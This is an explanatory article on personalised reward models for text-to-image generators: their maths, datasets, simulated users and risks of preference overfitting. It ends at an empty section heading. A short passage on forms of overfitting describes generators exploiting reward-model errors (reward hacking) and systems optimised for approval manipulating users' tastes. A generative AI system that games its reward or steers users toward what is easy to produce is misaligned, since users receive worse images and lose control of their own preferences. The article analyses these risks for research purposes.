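# Personalised reward models for text-to-image generation and the risk of preference overfitting

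## What a personalised reward model does

A personalised reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates how much a particular user or group of users will like a generated image. It works alongside a text-to-image generator, which produces images from written prompts. Developers use the reward model's scores to choose among the generator's images or to steer the generator towards higher-scoring ones. The first reward models built on large collections of human choices between generated images appeared in 2023, and they gave an image the same score for every user. Most of the work on personalised models dates from 2025 and 2026. Personalisation carries the risk of preference overfitting, which means fitting a user's recorded preferences so closely that the result serves that user, or other people, worse.

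### The generator and the score

Most generators in this research are diffusion models or flow models, which are closely related. Dang, Singh and colleagues outline how diffusion works in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*. During training, developers mix an image with random noise, in proportions that range from almost all image to almost all noise. A neural network receives the noisy image, the noise level and a text description, and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise. At each step, it uses the prompt to help estimate the noise, then removes some of it.

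Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time, and some are better than others. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) scored the emerging image of each candidate during a 40-step run. Every candidate scored low for the first 15 steps, and good and bad candidates became clearly distinguishable only after about 30.

The noise-prediction objective doesn't measure whether people like the resulting images. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) starts from the familiar problems of awkward limbs, odd facial expressions, and users having to pick through several outputs to find a usable one. A reward model automates that picking. It takes a prompt and an image and returns a number, r(prompt, image), that should be higher for images people prefer. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward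 Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two main uses for this score. A developer can generate several candidates and keep the highest-scoring one, or train the generator further to raise its images' average score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original generator. In both cases, errors in the score affect the resulting images.

A reward model's design can be fairly simple. PickScore, a widely used reward model, builds on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn a text and an image into one list of numbers each. To get the score, PickScore multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and rescales the total. Newer reward models often start from a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, and add a small network on top that outputs the score.

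### Learning a score from choices

The usual training data are pairs. Each record holds a prompt, two images made from it, and a note of which image a person preferred. To get from such choices to scores, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two images have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being the favourite. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every image would not change any prediction. A score of 3.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score.

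Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns high probability to the choices people made. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen image. The penalty is about 0.31 if the chosen image scores one point higher than the other image, and about 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Confident mistakes therefore receive the largest penalties and have the strongest effect on the parameters.

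Ties and rankings fit the same scheme. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) let users declare a tie and trained PickScore to give tied images equal probability. Xu and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine images per prompt, then split each ranking into pairs, up to 36 for a ranking of nine.

The formula treats every choice as partly random. It assumes that people will sometimes pick the lower-scoring image even when the scores are perfect, which keeps one careless click from badly distorting the model. But careless clicks and real differences in taste both appear in the data as choices against the majority, and a model cannot tell them apart without information about who made each choice.

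### Adding the user

A personalised reward model takes one more input. Dang and colleagues define the reward as a function of the prompt, the image and the user, so r(prompt, image) becomes r(prompt, image, user), and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes:

P(user u prefers A to B) = sigmoid(r(prompt, A, u) − r(prompt, B, u))

The user input might be an anonymous ID, some demographic details or a handful of past choices.

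*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) gives an example in which two people see the same pair of images for the prompt "Snow covered mountain range with wooden dock" and choose different ones because they weigh different qualities. In a similar case with invented numbers, image A is vivid and image B is muted, and Maya likes vivid pictures while Tom likes muted ones. A personalised model can score A two points higher for Maya and B two points higher for Tom, which gives an 88% predicted probability that each of them chooses the image they prefer.

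A population reward model ignores the user, so it gives A and B one score each for everyone. If A scores higher, the model is wrong about Tom, and if B does, it is wrong about Maya. Training on one choice from each person pulls the scores level, so the model predicts a 50% chance of either image for both of them. If two more people who share Maya's taste are added, the best fit is a lead of about 1.1 points for A, which predicts a 75% chance that any user will choose A. This accurately summarises the four people's choices but favours the wrong image for Tom every time. Collecting ten thousand more choices in the same proportions would not help him, because the model would still give each image a single score for everyone.

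A diverging pair is a pair of images that two users rank in opposite order. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) test their model separately on diverging pairs in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, because a population model can do no better than chance on them. On ordinary pairs, where most people agree, a population model may do nearly as well as a personalised one, so a test made up mostly of those pairs would be a poor measure of personalisation.

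PIGReward, built by Lee and colleagues, compares two images at a time. It works out from a user's past choices which qualities matter to that user, scores both images on each quality, and combines the scores to predict which image the user would prefer. A personalised reward model can also predict the taste of a group. Maerten and colleagues do this by averaging what their model has learned about everyone who fits a demographic profile, such as an age range.

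### The population models and their data

The population models PickScore, ImageReward and the Human Preference Score (HPS) series recur as baselines and building blocks. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the second version of HPS, and *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced the third. *HPSv3++* (2026) also uses the HPS name.

| Model | Starting point | Human judgements | Who made them |
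|---|---|---|---|
| HPS (2023) | CLIP | 25,205 choices, each of one image from two to four | 2,659 users of a Discord channel |
| ImageReward (2023) | BLIP, another image-and-text model | 136,892 pairs | Recruited and trained annotators |
| PickScore (2023) | CLIP | 583,747 training pairs | 4,375 users of a web app |
| HPS v2 (2023) | CLIP | 798,090 pairwise choices | 57 contractors, including 7 quality checkers |
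| HPSv3 (2025) | A Qwen vision-language model | 1.17 million pairs | Screened annotators, plus picks by Midjourney users |

The last column matters more than the totals because the groups judged images under different conditions. The Discord and web-app users judged images for prompts they had written themselves, with some picture already in mind, while the contractors and trained annotators judged images for other people's prompts, under instructions that affected their choices. ImageReward's annotators rated each image for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking, and *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) gives this as the reason ImageReward puts more weight on matching the prompt than PickScore does. So a population score already reflects a particular view of what makes an image good.

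It also hides a lot of disagreement. Xu and colleagues found that two of their annotators agreed on about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. In the HPS v2 data, agreement depended heavily on which models were being compared. Annotators agreed 93% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65% of the time when comparing it with its predecessor, Stable Diffusion 1.4. A plausible explanation is that obvious flaws decide the first kind of comparison, while taste matters more in the second. If so, personal differences should matter more as generators improve.

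HPSv3 removes most disagreement from its training data. Ma and colleagues showed each pair of images to between 9 and 19 annotators and trained only on pairs with an agreement-based confidence above 95%, except in the Midjourney portion, which records individual users' picks. HPSv3 also gives each image a range of plausible scores instead of a single value, to reduce the effect of errors and inconsistencies in the labels. Both methods are sensible for modelling what most people like, but they discard the information that is useful for a personalised model, because the pairs that split the annotators are the most likely to show how people differ.

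### Taste and subject

The older and more common meaning of "personalised image generation" is putting a particular subject into new scenes. DreamBooth and Textual Inversion, two well-known methods, enable a generator to do this using a few photographs of a specific dog, face or object. Maerten and colleagues distinguish this from personalising to taste, which concerns how an image looks, feels and is composed. Someone could use DreamBooth to place their own dog on a beach and still dislike the harsh lighting in every result, which is the kind of problem a personalised reward model addresses.

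Subject and taste personalisation sometimes overlap. *PrefGen* (2025) describes an experiment with preference histories in which the liked and disliked images showed different breeds of dog. Given only the prompt "a photo of a dog", the system produced dogs of the preferred breed, so a learned taste can include content as well as style. The two are more reliably distinguished by what the user supplies, which is a specific thing to reproduce in subject personalisation and a record of likes and dislikes in taste personalisation.

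### Four forms of preference overfitting

In machine learning, overfitting usually means that a model has fitted quirks of its training data and does worse on new data. "Preference overfitting" has no settled technical meaning, and researchers use "overfitting" and related terms for several different problems. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) applies the word to generators tuned directly on preference pairs, which can collapse onto a narrow range of outputs with too much training. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025), a paper about simulated movement, "preference over-optimization" results from optimising a model for an incomplete signal based on too little feedback. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) deals with language models that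 apply a user's preference when the context calls for ignoring it. The broad definition given at the start covers four problems, which need different tests and remedies.

One way a personalised reward model can overfit is by learning noise from a small number of choices. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest use of "overfitting" in this sense. It starts from a list of about 512 visual attributes, such as art style, colour palette and mood, and warns against fitting a separate weight for each one to a few of a user's choices. Suppose a user has made ten choices, and the two images in every pair differ on all 512 attributes. An attribute unrelated to the user's taste still has a 1 in 512 chance of matching all ten choices, because it was either always picked or always avoided. Across 512 irrelevant attributes, we would expect one such false pattern on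 average. The model might conclude that the user loves wooden docks when the docks were a coincidence. Such errors show up when the model predicts choices it did not see in training.

A generator can also exploit errors in the reward. Suppose a user asks for four cats, and the reward model counts poorly but gives high scores to soft light. Selecting or training for a high score then favours a well-lit picture of three cats. Su and colleagues found this kind of weakness in HPSv3, which scored 62.7% on a counting test where guessing would score 50%. Researchers usually call the exploitation of such errors reward hacking, or "reward overoptimization", the term in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, though some also call it overfitting. *Improving Long-Text Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) traces "overfitting" in tuned generators to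 the part of a preference score that does not depend on the prompt. Predicting a user's past choices well offers limited protection, because the generator can produce images unlike any that the user has judged.

Entrenching biased tastes is a different problem, because the model may be predicting the user correctly. If a user keeps choosing male figures for prompts about surgeons, an accurate personalised model learns this, and the generator starts returning men whenever the prompt doesn't specify the surgeon's sex. If the user is illustrating a hospital brochure, the harm falls on other people. Bai and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that personalised generation may reinforce biased preferences, though they did not test for it. Population models can have a similar fault. Maerten and colleagues infer from differences between age groups that such models "overfit" to the tastes of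 whichever groups dominate the annotation.

The last form of overfitting is the narrowing or manipulation of a user's taste over time. A user picks a few misty landscapes, so the generator makes more of them. The user then chooses mostly between misty landscapes, and the refitted model predicts a preference for mist with more confidence. The user never sees other pictures they might have come to love. Manipulation can occur if developers optimise a system for approval over many sessions, because the system can raise its score by shifting the user's taste towards images that are easy to produce. The other forms of overfitting concern a model's fit to data or to a reward, but here the person changes as well. A test on past choices could miss the problem entirely, because the user's new choices would keep confirming the model's predictions. Most of the evidence comes from theory and from recommender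 systems, the software that selects videos or products for people.

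## Collecting preferences from individual users

A developer needs a record of what each user likes to fit a personalised reward model. The developer can ask users to choose between images, rank them, rate them or write about them, or can log users' ordinary behaviour. These methods differ in how much effort they take and which parts of a person's taste they capture. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair because a model can't recover distinctions that are missing from the data.

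### What each kind of feedback reveals

The simplest way to collect preferences is to ask users which of two images they prefer. Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore, came from a web app that collected these choices. The user wrote a prompt, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one and the user chose again, until they changed the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues piloted three versions: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. The last version kept users most engaged and produced the most agreement between raters.

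A choice takes seconds, but it doesn't show how strong the preference is or what caused it. *ViPer* (Salehi, Shafiei et al., 2024) gives the example of someone who likes cool colours and realistic art but dislikes warm colours and pixel art. This person has to give a single answer about pixel art in cool colours, even though they like the colours and dislike the style. The user's purpose also affects the choice. Someone who pictured a red car may reject a prettier picture of a blue one. When Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict the app users' choices, these judges scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing, under a rule that gave partial credit for ties. The judges could see the prompt and the images but not what the user originally had in mind.

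Rankings collect more information per screen than a single choice between two images. Four images can be ranked in 24 orders, so one ranking holds at most as much information as four or five separate two-image choices. If a developer splits the ranking into six pairs and trains the model on them as independent choices, its predictions about the user will be more confident than the evidence allows. Rankings also force an order on images that the user may find equally good, and they don't show whether the top image was excellent or merely the least bad.

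A slider shows how much a person likes an image. Maerten and colleagues presented one image at a time and asked users to rate it on a continuous scale with five labelled points, from "bad" to "excellent". Ratings are also efficient, because any two images a person has rated can be compared. Fifteen ratings give 105 pairs, and 365 give more than 66,000, though many of those pairs are near-ties whose small differences may be noise. The main drawback is that people use scales differently, so a score of 60 may be high for a harsh rater but low for a generous one. The wording of the question matters too. Maerten and colleagues asked users to consider how beautiful an image was as well as how much they liked it and felt drawn to it, so a person who admires a picture without liking it has to combine both reactions in one number.

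Written comments are the only format that asks for reasons. In Salehi and colleagues' system, users pick images from a set of about 50 in varied styles and explain what they like or dislike about each. A language model turns the comments into lists of liked and disliked attributes, such as "gloomy" or "vibrant colours". Comments on as few as eight images can be enough if they are descriptive, and the twenty people in the user study commented on 8 to 20 images each. Salehi and colleagues considered letting users tick attributes on a list instead, but the list had about 500 entries, and some are hard to picture without an example.

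Comments take the most effort. Some people find it difficult to put visual taste into words, and others won't bother. In *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation*, Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) let paid raters add a critique of up to 12 words to each choice, and most never did. A system that depends on comments will therefore model the preferences of articulate and patient users most accurately.

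Logging behaviour requires no extra effort from users. Clicks, saved images and published images accumulate during normal use and reflect real projects instead of a rating task, but they are the hardest signals to interpret. A person may click on an image because it is strange, or save it for a client whose taste they don't share. An image's position on the screen and the user's earlier interactions can also influence a choice. Nabati and colleagues acknowledge this, although their user model assumes that choices follow preferences. Logged histories can also reveal sensitive information about a person.

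*ImageGem* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), the largest behavioural dataset, provides only indirect evidence of individual preferences. It covers the public activity of about 57,000 users of Civitai, a site where people share generated images and small add-on files that customise a generator. The dataset records emoji reactions only as totals for each image, so individual preferences have to be inferred from what each person made and posted. About 1.7 million of the 4.9 million images are showcase pictures for add-ons, which may reflect the add-on more than its maker's taste. To get pairs of better and worse images for an experiment on general preferences, Guo and colleagues grouped similar prompts and paired the images using Human Preference Score v2, a population reward model. The resulting preference data therefore reflect that model's scores.

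### The main datasets

Only a few collections of generated images identify the person behind each judgement. Pick-a-Pic includes anonymous user IDs, but Kirstain and colleagues designed it to capture general preferences. Its validation and test sets each contain 500 examples, one per user, so researchers cannot use them to check whether a model has learned a particular person's taste. Those who want to study individuals have to regroup the data themselves. Because the app kept the winning image on screen for the next comparison, a careless split can put the same prompt, or even the same image, in both the training and the test data.

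According to Lee and colleagues, PIP (2024) was the first dataset built for personalised generation. It contains users' own prompts and the images generated from them. PASTA, the dataset from Nabati and colleagues, records longer exchanges. Each rater began with a short prompt and worked through five turns with a language model that expanded the prompt in four ways. Each turn showed 16 images in four columns, one column for each expanded prompt, and the rater picked the column whose best image came closest to the original idea. Choosing a column is quick, but it doesn't record which of the four images the rater thought came closest.

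Lee and colleagues built PIGBench to bring out differences in taste. They had GPT-4o expand each simple prompt into four variants with different styles and content, then asked people to rank the resulting images. They removed sets that seemed unlikely to divide opinion, which left 100. This filter leaves more disagreement for a personalised model to capture, but PIGBench therefore cannot measure how often people disagree in ordinary use.

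For PAMELA, about 200 people rated images from a common pool, whereas Pick-a-Pic users wrote their own prompts. Fifteen people rated each image. The pool has 1,977 artistic and 3,100 photorealistic images, and Maerten and colleagues varied style and subject separately so that a liking for watercolour would not be confused with a liking for harbours. Users also gave their age, gender and nationality.

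An older line of work studies personal taste in photographs, as in PARA (2022), and in artworks, as in LAPIS (2025). Both datasets have many raters per image. Neither contains generated images, but Maerten and colleagues trained their model on both alongside PAMELA.

| Dataset | Users | Images | Average record per user | Raters per image | Image source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 6,394 | Up to 2 million | 150 choices | 1 | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL variants, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 |
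| PIP | 3,115 | 300,000 | 96 images, no dislikes | 1 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| PASTA (human part) | About 100 | Over 500,000 | 350 column choices | 1 | Stable Diffusion XL |
| ImageGem | 57,000 | 4.9 million | 48 posted images per uploader | None identified | Generators customised by users |
| PIGBench | 75 | About 400 | 5 to 15 rankings of four images | About 4 | Stable Diffusion XL |
| PAMELA | About 200 | 5,077 | 365 ratings | 15 | Flux 2, Nano Banana |
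| PARA | 438 | 31,220 | 1,800 ratings | About 25 | Photographs |
| LAPIS | 552 | 11,723 | 510 ratings | About 24 | Artworks |

Several of the averages are total judgements divided by users, which hides large differences between people. Kirstain and colleagues capped each user's interactions, initially at 1,000, to stop a few enthusiasts from dominating. Papers also report different user counts for the same dataset. Lee and colleagues list 5,143 users for PASTA, but Nabati and colleagues report about 100 raters, so the larger figure probably counts sessions. For PIP, Lee and colleagues list 1,002 users and Maerten and colleagues list 3,115.

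### Separating taste from quality

The number of raters per image matters because a high rating has several possible causes. A simple way to write this down is:

rating = image quality + the user's rating habit + the user's taste for this image + noise

Suppose Maya gives a picture 78 out of 100. If nobody else has rated it, we can't tell whether the picture is excellent, Maya is generous, or it suits her in particular. Now suppose 15 people have rated it, their average is 70, and Maya usually scores images 10 points below everyone else. Her expected rating is 60, so the other 18 points come from her taste plus noise. If ratings of one image typically vary by about 20 points from person to person, an average of 15 ratings will be off by about 5 points, and an average of four will be off by about 10. With few raters, errors in the estimate of quality can be as large as the personal differences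 the model is supposed to learn.

Even with 15 raters, a developer can't tell how much of a single rating is taste and how much is noise. That takes repeated judgements from the same person, or a pattern across many images, such as Maya rating every muted picture above its average. The developer also needs to know who gave each rating. AVA, a 2012 collection of 255,000 photographs, has about 200 ratings per photograph, enough to show very precisely how good people think it is, but a developer can't tell who disagrees because the ratings aren't labelled by user.

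In Pick-a-Pic, each person judges images made for their own prompt, so the data contain no pairs of images that different users judged differently. Much of what a model can learn from the pairs is also common to all users. Some pairs compare two generators, or two settings for how strongly a generator follows the prompt, and users clearly favoured some of these options overall. A model can do well on those pairs by recognising the more popular generator or setting.

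Researchers disagree about how much personal taste remains in Pick-a-Pic's labels. *PreferThinker* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the labels as reflecting general preferences even when grouped by user, and Lee and colleagues find that the data lack distinct variation between users. However, Bai and colleagues found that a model with personal weights predicted 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points more of the users' held-out choices than one with the same weights for everyone. This gain is large enough to show that the dataset contains a personal signal. The signal may not be all taste, since a user who returns to the same subjects and prompts is also easier to predict.

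Disliked images help for a similar reason. If a user's saved pictures all show soft light, the user may prefer it, the generator may produce it by default, or the user may never have seen the alternative. A rejected image with hard light would help distinguish these explanations. The Bradley-Terry model needs a losing image in every pair, and collections such as PIP and ImageGem don't supply one. If developers treat unsaved images as disliked, they will mislabel those the user liked but had no use for.

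Likes may still carry more information than dislikes. Salehi and colleagues had GPT-4 infer the tastes of simulated users from their comments, then match each inferred profile to the right user among five. Liked attributes alone gave the correct match 92.4% of the time and disliked attributes alone 45.8%, compared with 20% for guessing. The users and their comments were artificial, so the exact figures may not apply to real users, but the result suggests that dislikes work better as a contrast to likes than as a replacement for them.

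### Simulated users

Real preference data are scarce, so several groups have simulated users instead. Xu, Zhou and colleagues created 80,000 of them for PreferThinker, a model that predicts a user's taste from example images. They asked 100 people which visual elements matter most, and the top answers were art style, colour, detail, art medium and saturation. They then collected 288 words for these elements, such as names of styles and colours, and gave each simulated user a random profile of likes and another of dislikes. An image generator combined these profiles with ordinary prompts to produce each user's liked and disliked images, along with two new candidates to judge. The resulting dataset contains 1.36 million images, with a known correct answer for every user.

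When developers simulate users, they know each user's true taste, which no survey of real people could give them, so they can check whether a model predicts the right choice for the right reason. Simulation can also create data that don't otherwise exist. Salehi and colleagues found no collection that linked people's comments to their visual preferences, so they created 5,000 simulated users and had GPT-4 write comments for them, with occasional typos and sarcasm.

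Personalised reward models are often less accurate on real users than on simulated ones. PreferThinker chose the right image for 92% to 97% of simulated users, including those whose profiles it had not seen in training. On 894 real users from Pick-a-Pic, it scored 65.7%, while PickScore, which does not model individual users, scored 67.9%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PreferThinker, because PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic and many of the choices in that dataset depend on general quality. Even so, the high scores on simulated users have little support from real-user data.

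One reason for the gap is circularity. The words in a simulated user's profile go into the prompts for that user's images, and the model's task is to recover those words from the pictures. Real people's tastes don't start as a list of five words. They also depend on the occasion, so someone may want muted colours for a portrait and bright ones for a child's birthday card. Simulated users are also unusually consistent. In a small experiment, Bai and colleagues created five users who never clicked carelessly and whose choices followed a fixed weighted sum of five image scores, the same kind of formula that the method fits. After 100 training choices each, the fitted weights predicted about 90% of these users' new choices, compared with about 77% in their tests on real people.

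Simulated populations can also be more varied than real ones. Salehi and colleagues required any two of their simulated users to share no more than 15% of their combined attributes. The real people in their study were less distinct, and some liked images made for others because their tastes were similar. A model trained on sharply different users may predict strong individual preferences for people who have only mild ones.

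Simulated users work better as a supplement to real ones than as a replacement. Nabati and colleagues learned a set of user types from real choices and used them to simulate more than 30,000 five-turn sessions. They trained three versions of their image assistant, one on simulated sessions, one on real sessions and one on both. Human raters then compared each version with an untrained language model. Training on simulated sessions alone made the assistant slightly worse than the untrained model. Training on real sessions improved it, and training on both worked best. This is good evidence for adding simulated users to real ones during training, and for keeping simulated users out of the final test.

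### Old images, narrow samples and unsafe content

Preference data becomes outdated quickly. Most of the generators used for Pick-a-Pic, PIP, PASTA and PIGBench date from 2023 or earlier, and their images have faults that newer models rarely produce. A user who kept rejecting deformed hands in 2023 was choosing well-drawn images over badly drawn ones, and those choices do little to help predict which of two well-drawn images the same user would like now. Maerten and colleagues warn that reward models trained on old images may even push newer generators back towards old flaws. To avoid this, they generated PAMELA's images with Flux 2 and Nano Banana, but both came out in 2025, so PAMELA will become outdated too.

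The people in these datasets don't represent the general public. Kirstain and colleagues recruited volunteers through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, ImageGem's users were enthusiasts who published their work on a specialist site, and PASTA relies on about 100 contractors. If a population model is trained on a skewed sample, the average preference it learns will be distorted. A personalised model can partly correct for this by learning from each new user, but it often starts by comparing the user with people in the training data. If none of them has similar taste, the comparison will be misleading. For example, Maerten and colleagues' model linked youth with a liking for saturated colour, and a developer with few older raters would be unlikely to notice this difference.

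Open collection also brings in harmful content. Kirstain and colleagues blocked a list of explicit phrases and banned users who generated explicit images, but acknowledged that some remained. An audit by Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues, *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024), found illegal abuse material in Pick-a-Pic. Researchers have been slow to stop using the dataset, partly because earlier results depend on it. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) still used its second version for training, to compare fairly with earlier methods, but took its user-study prompts from elsewhere.

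Larger datasets are harder to screen for harmful content. Maerten and colleagues could check all 5,077 of their images by hand before showing them to anyone. Guo and colleagues had more than five million, so they relied on the site's own ratings and a text classifier that flagged unsafe prompts. Automatic filters miss some harmful content, and a personalised model may also learn a user's preference for such content as accurately as a preference for watercolour.

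### A collection plan for a new user

Few new users will rate 365 images before they get anything back. The studies suggest that a developer who already has data from other people could start with about 40 quick judgements and a few comments. At ten seconds each, the judgements would take less than seven minutes. Numbers below that don't name a study are practical guesses.

1. Ask the user to rate 15 images on a slider. Every user should see the same images, and at least 15 other people should have rated each one beforehand. Maerten and colleagues tried between 5 and 25 rated images per new user. Pairwise accuracy rose from about 64% with five images to 66.3% with 15, then fell to about 65% with more. Only 27 people were in that test, so the fall may be chance, but there was no sign that a longer session would help.

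2. Show the user 20 pairs made from their own prompts, and allow ties. In Bai and colleagues' tests, personal weights beat shared ones even for users with only 11 to 20 training pairs. Both images should come from the same current generator with the same settings and differ in style, so that taste decides the choice. Use two new images each time instead of keeping the winner on screen.

3. Invite comments on eight of the rated images, four from the top of the user's list and four from the bottom. Eight is the low end of what Salehi and colleagues' participants wrote. The comments should be optional, since most of the PASTA raters skipped theirs.

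4. Set aside five of the 20 pairs for testing and fit the model to the other 15. Five choices are far too few to measure accuracy for one person. Even the 50 test pairs per user that Bai and colleagues held out leave a standard error of about six percentage points. Five pairs from each of 200 users, however, make 1,000 choices, which is enough to judge how well the system serves new users on average.

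5. Repeat five of the 15 fitting pairs later in the session with left and right swapped. A user who often reverses a choice is either nearly indifferent or not paying attention, and the model should give less weight to that user's answers and more to what it has learned from other people.

6. Store each answer with its date, prompt and generator. When the generator changes, ask the user to rate a new set of 15 images and check whether the old answers still predict the new ones before combining them.

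## Fitting personal weights over shared visual qualities

The most compact kind of personalised reward model scores every image on a few dozen visual qualities, then learns how much each quality matters to each user. Everyone shares the same scores, and only the weights are personal. If s(prompt, image) is the list of scores and λ_u is user u's list of weights, the reward is:

r_u(prompt, image) = λ_u · s(prompt, image)

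The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose there are only two qualities, saturation and detail. Image A scores 2 and 1 on them, and image B scores 0 and 2. Maya's weights are 1 and 0.5, so A gets 2.5 points and B gets 1, and the Bradley-Terry model gives an 82% chance that she picks A. Tom's weights are −1 and 0.5, where the negative weight means he dislikes saturation. For him, A gets −1.5 points and B gets 1, so the model gives a 92% chance that he picks B.

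This design needs little data from each person. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that a separate reward model for each user would typically need thousands of that user's choices. Their system, which applies the weighted-sum design to language models, needs only 10 to 20.

### From 512 attributes to 50 scores

PAT, a system that Bai and colleagues introduced in October 2026, applies the design to images. Its list of about 512 visual attributes comes from Salehi and colleagues. A large vision-language model marked each attribute as present or absent in each of 50,000 Pick-a-Pic images.

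Many attributes overlap. For example, a gloomy picture usually has dark colours too. Bai and colleagues therefore trained an autoencoder, in which one network compresses the 512 marks into 50 numbers and another tries to reconstruct the marks from those numbers. The reconstruction can be accurate only if the 50 numbers capture the main ways in which images differ. The finished system predicted 77.1% of users' held-out choices with the autoencoder and 76.6% with principal component analysis, a simpler method that makes each number a weighted sum of attributes.

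To score new images without the large model's marks, PAT uses an evaluator, a small network on top of SigLIP, an existing image-and-text model. The evaluator takes a prompt and an image and outputs 50 scores. Bai and colleagues trained it on about 36,000 pairs with two objectives. One pushes all 50 scores to be higher for the image the user chose. The other makes each score follow one of the autoencoder's numbers, using only the third of pairs that differ most on that number.

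These objectives conflict whenever a user chose the image with less of some quality. Bai and colleagues average the attribute objective over a third as many pairs, so it counts about three times as much on each pair it uses and should usually outweigh the other. Each score still mixes a visual quality with general appeal. None of the 50 scores has a simple name, so "saturation" in the examples below is a simplification.

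### What five choices can and cannot show

Once the evaluator is fixed, fitting a user's weights is ordinary logistic regression. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that this is a concave problem, which means that the search for the best weights can't get stuck on a merely good answer. Bai and colleagues choose the weights that maximise:

log P(choice 1) + … + log P(choice m) − γ(λ₁² + … + λ₅₀²)

The logarithmic terms come from the usual Bradley-Terry fit. The last term is a regularisation penalty on large weights, and γ sets its strength.

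The penalty is essential when data are scarce. Suppose a user sees five pairs of images and picks the more saturated one every time, and the saturation scores differ by 1 in each pair. Without a penalty, a weight of 5 fits these choices better than a weight of 3, and a weight of 50 fits better still. The best weight is therefore infinite, and the model predicts with certainty that the user will always choose the more saturated image. The table shows how the penalty changes this.

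| Times the user chose the more saturated image | γ | Fitted weight | Predicted chance of choosing it next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 | Infinite | 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.05 | 2.82 | 94% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.5 | 1.18 | 76% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 66% |
| 50 of 50 | 0.5 | 2.82 | 94% |

As the last row shows, the evidence grows with each choice while the penalty stays the same, so consistent choices gradually outweigh it. Fifty consistent choices at γ = 0.5 give the same weight as five at γ = 0.05.

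A penalty limits how confident the model becomes, but it doesn't separate real preferences from coincidences, like the wooden docks in the earlier example. With 50 independent irrelevant qualities, about three would match or oppose all five choices by chance. Suppose three match, and so fit the user's choices as well as saturation does. At γ = 0.5, the best fit gives each of the four qualities a weight of 0.53. If saturation favours the first image in the next pair and the three irrelevant qualities favour the second, the model gives a 74% chance to the second, which the user doesn't prefer.

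Adding weights for combinations of qualities makes the problem worse. Some set of 50 weights can perfectly fit almost any 50 choices, including choices made by tossing a coin, so a perfect fit to a short record is no evidence that the model has learned anything about the user.

More informative questions help. Shenfeld and colleagues choose each new pair to be the one for which the plausible weights give the most conflicting predictions. In the example above, saturation and the three coincidental qualities would point in opposite directions in such a pair. One answer about it would be more informative than answers about several pairs in which all four qualities moved together.

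### Borrowing from other users

A penalty that pulls weights towards zero treats a new user as someone with no preferences at all. Bai and colleagues reduce this problem by splitting each user's weights in two:

λ_u = G + b_u

G is a list of weights that all users share, and b_u is user u's deviation from those weights. The penalty applies only to b_u, so a user with little data gets weights close to G. Suppose G for saturation is 1 and γ is 0.5. The table gives the predicted chance that a user will choose the more saturated image of a new pair.

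| User's record | Penalty pulls towards zero | Penalty pulls towards G |
|---|---|---|
| No choices yet | 50% | 73% |
| Chose the more saturated image 5 times out of 5 | 76% | 85% |
| Chose the less saturated image 5 times out of 5 | 24% | 34% |

Pooling helps people with common tastes immediately, but it makes the model slower to adapt to people with unusual ones. The user in the last row has chosen against saturation five times, and the pooled model's estimate of that dislike is still less certain than the unpooled model's.

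The quality of G depends on whose choices were used to train it. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives a bound on the error of a reward model trained on many raters. With a fixed number of raters, some error remains however many choices each makes. For a fixed total number of choices, the bound is lowest when every choice comes from a different rater. These results apply to the shared parts of the model, since fitting a user's own weights still requires that user's choices.

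Another way to handle sparse data is to track uncertainty. PAT produces a single best estimate of each user's weights, with no indication of whether it rests on five choices or 500. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) instead draws many samples of weights that are plausible given a user's choices and a shared starting assumption. The samples should vary widely after five choices and much less after 500. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each user as a bell curve in a space of tastes, which narrows as choices accumulate. The method also moves its predictions towards 50% when the shared scores that matter to a user give conflicting results for a pair. It was more accurate than the population model and four personalised methods on three text datasets, for both seen and unseen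 users.

### Training the scores and weights together

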